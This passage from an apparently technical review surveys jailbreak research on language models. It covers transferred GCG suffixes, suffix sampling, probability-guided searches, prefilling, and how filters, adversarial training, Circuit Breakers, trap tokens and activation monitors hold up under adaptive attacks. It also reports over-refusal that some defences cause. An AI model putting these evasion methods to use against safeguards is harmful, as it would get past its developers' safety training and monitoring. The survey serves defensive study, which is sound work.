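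Even with the instruction and the better selection rule, GCG's success rate on Gemma-7B was only 7%, close to the failure that Meade and colleagues saw. Transfer also depended on the direction. Suffixes that BOSS found on Llama-2 worked on 82% of requests to Yi-1.5-9B, but suffixes it found on Yi worked on only 17% of requests to Llama-2. (The caption of the table with the Yi results describes its standard deviations as placeholders, so it is unclear how much these rates vary.)

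### Sampling from a distribution of suffixes

Another approach is to try many suffixes instead of choosing one. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a variational autoencoder on 1,686 GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues had made on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A variational autoencoder has an encoder network, which here compresses each suffix into a list of numbers, and a decoder network, which turns the list back into a suffix. Training keeps the lists close to random noise, so the decoder can turn new noise into new suffixes. Generating suffixes this way takes a fraction of a second and needs no gradients.

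For each of 100 AdvBench requests, they tried 100 suffixes and counted a success if any of them worked.

| Method | Success on GPT-4o |
| --- | --- |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier suffix generator, trained on Llama-2 suffixes | 1% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus with suffixes from more models | 22% |
| Suffixes drawn at random from SALSA's training set | 32% |
| SALSA | 45% |

AmpleGCG-Plus also had 100 tries but reached only 1%, so repeated tries alone probably don't explain SALSA's result. Much of the advantage comes from SALSA's training set, since random suffixes from it already reached 32%. Rajput and Subramanyam attribute this to the mix of model families, though three quarters of the suffixes came from Gemma. They take SALSA's further 13 points as evidence that it produces effective new suffixes instead of repeating old ones. That conclusion is less certain, because with 100 requests the 95% confidence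 intervals for the two rates overlap.

On Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded on 5% of requests with one suffix per request, 48% with 15 and 96% with 100. If every try had an independent 5% chance, the last two rates would be 54% and over 99%. The close match suggests that the successes were spread across most requests, whereas GCG's successes in the repeated-sampling experiments clustered on some. However, the 5% rests on only five successes, and a judge that occasionally misclassified harmless responses as harmful would produce a similar curve.

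Rajput and Subramanyam also report 100% success on three more recent open-weight models, including Olmo-3.1-32B, again with 100 tries per request. They give no success rate for repeated tries without a suffix on these models. Nguyen and colleagues had found that 100 tries without one could get harmful responses from Llama 2 on many requests, so it's hard to say how much the suffixes added.

BOSS suggests that a few suffixes are much more general than the rest, and that a good rule can find them using only the source model. SALSA suggests that most suffixes have a small chance of working on an unfamiliar model, and that an attacker succeeds by trying a varied set. Both can be true, because suffixes could differ greatly in strength while even the best ones fail on many requests.

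### Searching with token probabilities

An attacker doesn't have to rely on transfer if a closed model's interface returns token probabilities. GCG needs the weights only to shortlist token swaps, and the attacker can calculate the exact loss of each candidate if the interface returns enough probabilities.

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) used this to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model. At each step, their method generates thousands of variants of the best prompt so far, each with one random token changed. It scores them on a local model and sends only the 32 best to OpenAI's model for an exact score. The local model is only used to predict which changes might help, so they could use a base version of Mistral 7B, which would be useless for an ordinary transfer attack because it has no safety training to overcome.

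The attack made the model produce 80% of 574 harmful strings word for word for at most ten cents each, and 86% for at most twenty. In separate tests with open models, ordinary transfer never produced an exact string, even between two sizes of Vicuna.

The starting prompt contributed much of this success. It repeated the target string as often as would fit, which produced the target immediately in 28% of cases. With random starting prompts, the attack succeeded on only two of the 20 strings tried. Getting a text-completion model to repeat something is also easier than getting a chat model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

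Hayase and colleagues also tried a version for open models that uses neither gradients nor a local model. It tests one random swap at each position, then tries more swaps at the position where the loss fell most. On Vicuna-7B, it needed about 30% fewer loss evaluations than GCG to reach the same success rate. This suggests that a well-organised random search can work as well as one guided by gradients, at least on a weakly defended model.

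In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) needed only the probability that the first token of the response would be "Sure". They wrote a long prompt template by hand, adapted it to some of the models, and added a 25-token suffix. At each step they changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if it raised that probability. For harder requests, they started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

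With GPT-4 as the judge, they report success on all 50 of their AdvBench requests for every model in their main comparison, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. The attack used a template as well as a suffix, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the template succeeded every time without any search. The template also fixes the structure of the answer, which helps avoid responses that begin with "Sure" and then change the subject.

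Providers have since restricted access to these probabilities. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for text in the prompt around September 2023, and in March 2024 it changed the feature they had used to recover the probabilities of chosen tokens. They expected the later change to make the attack much more expensive, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the attack as ineffective after it.

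Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't use random search on the Claude models they attacked because those models returned no probabilities. They instead reused a prompt developed on GPT-4 Turbo, or prefilled Claude's response, which the interface allowed. They report 100% success on those models too, although the judge made many false-positive errors on Claude 2.1.

### Transfer to more recent closed models

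Transferred suffixes still work well on GPT-3.5 but much less often on newer closed models. Xu and colleagues reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with one suffix optimised on Vicuna, but found low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. GPT-3.5's resemblance to Vicuna can't fully explain its weakness, because suffixes optimised on Llama-2 in BOSS and on three other models in SALSA also worked on it.

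*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares several attacks on three closed models. Each cell gives the success rate for a single try, then the rate when the attack may use all its allowed queries.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 98% / 99% | 13% / 15% | 1% / 2% |
| DSN | 88% / 94% | 11% / 13% | 2% / 2% |
| I-GCG | 37% / 74% | 3% / 8% | 1% / 2% |
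| "Adaptive" | 93% / 100% | 5% / 9% | 12% / 44% |

The last attack is probably Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, which uses a handwritten template. Its 44% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a model can resist transferred GCG suffixes and still be vulnerable to another jailbreak.

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-4.1 but on none of those to GPT-5. Most of the other attacks tested also failed on every request to GPT-5, but the stronger version of the paper's own attack succeeded on 19%.

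Similar evidence comes from prompt injection, although it doesn't measure refusal of harmful requests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B and tested the successful ones on other models. Success was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 1.9% for suffixes made for a single task and 7.7% for universal ones. The suffixes still worked 22% to 30% of the time on much larger Qwen models, so model size alone doesn't explain the low rates on the closed models.

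GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and these rates may not apply to the stronger models their developers have released since. The rates may be low because safety training has improved, because the companies filter inputs or outputs, or because the small open models used in the search have too little in common with the targets. A gradient search on the closed model itself would help distinguish these explanations, but only its developer can run one.

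## How well can training and filters resist optimised inputs?

Developers can defend a model by checking or altering prompts before the model reads them, by training the model to resist attacks, or by monitoring its activations. Researchers can test these defences on open-weight models using gradient searches. The results depend heavily on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning its designers know the defence and adjust the attack to it.

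### Filtering and altering prompts

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It catches most GCG suffixes, which usually look like gibberish because the search picks tokens only for their effect on the loss.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) proposes a different defence, which runs the model on several copies of the prompt, each with random character changes, and goes with the majority outcome. It relies on the fact that small changes can break optimised suffixes. Changing 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes, by inserting random ones or overwriting a continuous stretch, cut their success rate to below 1%.

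*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared these and other defences on 100 JailbreakBench requests. The table shows the success rates of three attacks, as judged by GPT-4o. The second attack is AutoDAN-Liu, and the third is Andriushchenko and colleagues' template with random search.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GCG | 28% | 4% | 10% |
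| Qwen-2.5-7B | AutoDAN-Liu | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Template and random search | 94% | 94% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | GCG | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | AutoDAN-Liu | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Template and random search | 85% | 85% | 3% |
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 71% | 9% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B | AutoDAN-Liu | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Vicuna-13B | Template and random search | 77% | 77% | 69% |

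The perplexity filter had no effect on the two attacks that consist mostly of fluent text. Li and Liu's suffixes got past such a filter because they are also fluent. A threshold low enough to reject such text would also reject many ordinary messages.

Majority voting makes SmoothLLM stronger or weaker depending on how fragile the attack is. If random changes ruin the attack in each of nine copies with probability 0.8, a majority of the copies resist it 98% of the time. If that probability is only 0.3, a majority resist it just 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy. A fluent prompt can survive many typing errors because its meaning is still clear, and SmoothLLM barely affected AutoDAN-Liu's fluent prompts on Qwen and Vicuna. SmoothLLM added an average of 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.09 seconds for the perplexity filter.

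SmoothLLM's original mathematical guarantee assumed that changing at least k characters of a suffix always makes the attack fail. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes instead that such a change makes it fail with probability at least 1 − ε, and derives the probability that the whole defence succeeds. This guarantee covers only attackers who don't adapt their suffix to the random changes. An attacker who searched for a suffix that survives these changes could make ε much larger than tests on ordinary GCG suffixes suggest.

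### Training on attacks found during training

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. In its standard form, which comes from research on images, it solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the correct output and δ for a change the attacker may make. The inner optimisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the most damaging change to the input. The outer optimisation keeps that input fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Training alternates between the two, so the attacks keep pace with the model.

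For a chat model, the inner optimisation is a jailbreak search. It looks for a δ that makes a harmful response h likely. The outer optimisation then minimises

−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(u | q)

The first term raises the probability of a refusal r, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful response. The third raises the probability of a good answer u to an ordinary question q. Without the third term, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

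*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which uses GCG for the inner search. Running GCG from scratch at every training step would take far too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step it improves eight of them with five GCG steps each, and it regularly replaces a fifth of the pool. After this training, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

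R2D2 also made the model refuse harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests worded as commands. Common benchmarks missed this because they test models without the chat template, and R2D2's refusals depend strongly on that template.

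### Training on changes to embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues made the inner search much cheaper by attacking embeddings instead of tokens. They add a small vector to the embedding of every prompt token and update all these vectors together:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(h | x + δ))

This attack applies Goodfellow and colleagues' image attack in small steps of size α, with a limit on the length of each vector. It doesn't have to test hundreds of token swaps, because the gradient is accurate for small changes and the result never has to be real text. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, while R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes for one attack. One weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568, and the whole training run needed at least 299 times fewer passes.

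Xhonneux and colleagues trained several small models against attacks that alter embeddings, a method called CAT, and found that GCG and other text attacks then succeeded less often. This wasn't an obvious result, because the alterations were limited to at most a tenth of the length of a typical embedding, which is usually too little to reach another token. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT, compared with 40% for R2D2. A variant of the training without the embedding attack didn't improve Gemma's robustness, so the attack was responsible for the improvement.

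They also found that models with a higher loss under the embedding attack had a higher loss under GCG (correlation 0.99), but their p-value implies that they compared only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It uses a simplified model of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, and proves an upper bound on the error under text attacks that falls as training allows larger embedding changes.

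For the second term of the outer loss, Xhonneux and colleagues tried an unlikelihood loss, as R2D2 does, but couldn't get a model that was both robust and useful. They went back to log p(h | x + δ) and, because it has no lower bound, added a cut-off to keep it from dominating training. Their other method, CAPO, aims for a fixed gap between the refusal and the harmful response, relative to the original model. This keeps the model close to the original, so CAPO needs no data on ordinary questions.

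Both methods trade usefulness for robustness. Depending on the size of the embedding changes and the settings for CAPO's loss, the same Gemma model ranged from robust but useless to slightly more capable but less robust than the original.

Averaging the loss over a batch can hide a few attacks that still work. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with an expression whose main part is

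λ · log( average of exp(L / λ) )

where L is the loss on each example. The gradient then weights each example in proportion to exp(L / λ). With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last example normally gets a quarter of the weight. It gets 48% if λ is 4 and 95% if λ is 1.

They added this reweighting to CAT, CAPO and MixAT, which combines embedding and text attacks. The table shows results before and after, using whichever of their two ways of setting λ gave the lower GCG success rate.

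| Model | Training | GCG success | Score on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.5% → 5% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 32.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 22.5% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 12.5% → 5% | 90% → 100% |

In two of the five rows, a large part of the gain came with many more wrong refusals. On Llama-3 with CAT, the other way of setting λ avoided these refusals, but GCG still succeeded on 17.5% of requests. MixAT had the best balance. These tests used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 points. GCG also succeeded on only 10% of requests to Llama-3 without any of this training. This suggests the attack was weak, since GCG reached 44.5% on the same model in the Circuit Breakers paper. Zhang and colleagues caution that reweighting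 known attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones.

### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make the model unable to continue a harmful answer, however the attacker gets it to start one. Their training changes the activations that the model has while it processes harmful text. On such text, it minimises

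max(0, cos(original activations, new activations))

If the original activations are (3, 4), new activations of (4, −3) are perpendicular to them, so the cosine and the loss are zero. The later layers then receive activations quite unlike those that lead to the harmful answer, and the model usually breaks off or produces nonsense. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to the originals. The training requires examples of harmful answers but not of attacks.

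The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. The embedding attack optimises the input embeddings with no limit on their size.

| | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with Circuit Breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
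| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than Mistral with Circuit Breakers, but it was much weaker against the other three attacks in the table. R2D2's lower MT-Bench score may partly reflect different training, since it started from Mistral's base model. Circuit Breakers aims to disrupt later tokens, which ordinary safety training leaves almost unchanged, and the low success of prefilling fits that aim. Qi and colleagues' recovery training had a similar effect on prefilling but was less effective against GCG. Circuit Breakers also made the models refuse slightly more ordinary requests, with refusals rising from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3.

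Schwinn and Geisler (2024) question the embedding results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. An attacker who can set embeddings to any value should nearly always succeed, so a success rate of 10% suggests a problem with the attack. They didn't tune the attack's settings, but changing its optimiser and starting point raised success to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. When they also generated 20 responses per request during the search and counted the request as a success if any response succeeded, the rate was 100% on both models.

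A successful embedding attack doesn't prove that a text prompt would work, but text attacks have since succeeded too. IRIS got past Circuit Breakers on some requests, and a later attack based on reinforcement learning did so on every HarmBench request.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A gradient attack can fail on a vulnerable model if the gradient doesn't point towards the inputs that would work. Croce and Hein's image classifier was an example, because rounding had turned most of the gradient into zeros. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases in which the design of a defence causes this. They describe three kinds:

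- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, for example because the defence rounds the input.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random changes.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or large on their way through a very long calculation.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found obfuscated gradients in seven. The researchers got around these by replacing a step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, averaging gradients over the random changes, or rewriting a long calculation. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients.

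They list five signs that an attack has failed because of poor gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the weights works better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on its changes doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

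Schwinn and Geisler applied the third test to Circuit Breakers. The second test must be applied carefully to text, because attacks often differ in what they may change as well as in whether they use gradients. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 far more often than GCG did, but PAIR rewrites the whole request while GCG only adds a suffix. A fairer comparison would give a gradient search and a random search the same number of suffix tokens and the same loss.

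Researchers can also plot the loss around an input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for an image defence and found a spiky surface full of local minima, where a search gets stuck. Switching off the defence's random changes made the surface much smoother, though a large local minimum remained.

### Setting traps for the search

Du and colleagues interfere with the search on purpose. Their defence, Snare, fine-tunes a model around 100 rare "trap" tokens, which hardly ever appear in normal messages. The training adds four losses, which have these aims:

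- A suffix with a trap token should have a lower attack loss than the same suffix without it.
- The gradient should rank a trap token above every ordinary token.
- The attack loss on trapped suffixes should nevertheless stay too high for a harmful answer.
- The model should respond to trapped suffixes with harmless text that doesn't look like a refusal.

An attacker who follows the loss should therefore get a useless suffix. If the suffix works, it should contain trap tokens, which the operator can look for in the prompt.

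Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on three models. The average success rate was 53% without a defence and 8.3% with the Snare defence. With Snare, only 1% of all attempts both succeeded and escaped tracing. The operator could trace 109 of the 124 successful jailbreaks, or 88%. But a single attack designed for transfer produced 91 of the 124, and the operator could trace all of those. Of the other 33, the operator could trace only 18, including four of the nine from GCG.

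Most of the protection seems to come from making the attacks fail. On Qwen, only 20% of GCG's suffixes contained a trap token, yet none of the suffixes worked. Part of the effect also depends on how the attacker measures success, since an attacker with a better judge would keep searching after a harmless response. AutoDAN-Liu stops as soon as a response contains no refusal phrase, so the harmless text made it stop early and wrongly report success on 96% to 100% of requests.

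Snare's side effects vary between models. Qwen's score on a set of science questions fell from 82.6% to 78.4%, while Llama-3's rose from 70.0% to 76.2%. Vicuna's score on a test of general knowledge fell by four points. Snare wrongly traced about 0.2% of harmless texts on Qwen and Llama-3, but 5% on Vicuna, where it has to match strings of characters instead of tokens.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. These attackers excluded some or all of the trap tokens, penalised them in the loss, or ran GCG for up to 4,000 steps, but none succeeded. A plot showed a rugged loss surface, similar to the spiky surface of the image defence, on which the search kept changing direction.

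Obfuscated gradients may therefore explain some of Snare's success, but probably not all of it. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search uses no gradients, and its success rate also fell from 85% to 0% on Llama-3. However, that attack still tries to raise the probability of an affirmative opening, and Snare reshapes this kind of loss. The adaptive tests all used GCG on Qwen. An unlimited embedding attack, or a loss based on the refusal signal or a judge's score, would be a harder test.

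### Defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and gave it plenty of compute. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

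| Defence | What it changes | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety prompt | – | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | activations on harmful text | – | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

The 96% for RPO came from a gradient attack and the 98% from reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts and learns from their scores. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other methods. A defence that stops GCG may therefore fail against more general attacks. In the *Claudini* experiments, however, AI agents designed gradient-based optimisers that did defeat Meta-SecAlign, on a simpler task. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of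 the time, while the more than 500 participants in a human competition together succeeded every time.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each test used the set-up from that defence's original paper. They also give little indication of the resources an attack needs, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether one exists. A defence that makes attacks need a hundred times more resources could still deter many people.

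Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise. Based on research on images, they expect real robustness only from training that keeps searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Their 12 defences didn't include R2D2, CAT or MixAT, which train this way, so they didn't test whether the findings from images apply to these methods.

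Defences that monitor activations have the same problem with fixed tests. JBShield looks for two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks, and flags a prompt if both are strong. Its developers reported that GCG-based attacks never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, even when adapted to the defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger adaptive attack that succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the full system, which also adjusts the activations. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the rates reached up to 64.1% and 38.0%. These rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate suffix, so 53.4% corresponds to 47 of the 100 requests.

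They then built a replacement, called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five prompt tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these with the usual pattern for plain harmless requests and the usual pattern for plain harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

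Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is their average for one kind of request, and Σ describes how they vary together. If f were a single number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both patterns. It doesn't flag a plain harmful request, which the model should refuse anyway. It can be calibrated without examples of jailbreaks.

At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. A random attack prompt had a higher distance than a random ordinary one 99% of the time. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attempt succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed 13 times as many search steps. An attack has to weaken the refusal signal while keeping its strength normal at many places in the model, and these aims conflict.

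RTV is more promising than JBShield, but the evidence for it is narrow. Seven of 100 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Most attempts used nearly all of the 600 steps the search allowed. All tests used one model, and RTV's designers ran the attacks themselves. RTV also caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR and 72% from AutoDAN-Liu, because fluent jailbreaks produce activations much like those of harmless requests. JBShield caught 77% and 97%, though it had examples of each kind of attack to learn from.

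### Larger models and longer reasoning

Tan and colleagues' comparison left open whether larger models are harder to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares models of different sizes in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on classification tasks and on harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Greater size alone sometimes made models more resistant to GCG, but the trend was noisy and depended on the task.

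Model size helped more when combined with adversarial training. Larger models learned more from each adversarial example, but each example took so much more compute that they gained less robustness for the same total compute. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often at every model size studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, the defender would eventually have the advantage, but the experiments don't reach that point.

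In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more compute on reasoning before answering, without training them against the attacks. Success rates fell for a variety of attacks and in many cases approached zero, although there were important exceptions.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they forced the models to reason for longer. But they point out that this assumes the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was accessible, longer reasoning made the models less robust. This could happen because each extra token is another chance for something harmful to start. If that chance were an independent 0.01% per token,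 the probability of at least one harmful start would be 1% over 100 tokens and 63% over 10,000.

The two papers therefore agree about final answers when the reasoning is hidden, but disagree about how often it is hidden. Wu and Xiang argue that hidden reasoning can still cause harm if the model uses tools while it reasons, and that attackers can sometimes extract the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning directly.

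The benefit also seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' finding that reasoning seldom changes a model's decision to refuse. However, they tested other models and measured how often the decision changed, not how attack success rates fall as the model uses more compute. Even if reasoning changes few decisions overall, it could still matter for the few requests on which an attack nearly works.

### Why a failed attack gives no guarantee

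A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists. A failed attack shows only that the search didn't find one. In terms of the loss, any suffix s that a search finds satisfies

L(s) ≥ lowest loss over all suffixes

An attacker measures the lowest loss that the search found, but the model's safety depends on the most harmful suffix that exists. A GCG run tests only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, and Carlini and colleagues' test on GPT-2 showed that optimisers can miss solutions that exist. The loss may also be a poor measure of harm, in which case the suffix with the lowest loss may not be the most dangerous.

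Athalye and colleagues write that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Nasr and colleagues say that experiments cannot prove that a defence is secure and can at best fail to break it. A failed attack is stronger evidence for the defence when the attackers knew how it worked, had a large budget, and used a method that succeeds on similar undefended models.

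A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tried, but only where its assumptions hold. Derya and Sunar mention erase-and-check, a defence that removes tokens from a prompt and checks what remains. If the attacker has added a suffix of limited length, one of the shortened prompts is the original request without the suffix. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch the request with any suffix up to that length, provided the check would recognise the request as harmful on its own. The guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests, and the defence requires a separate check for every shortened prompt.
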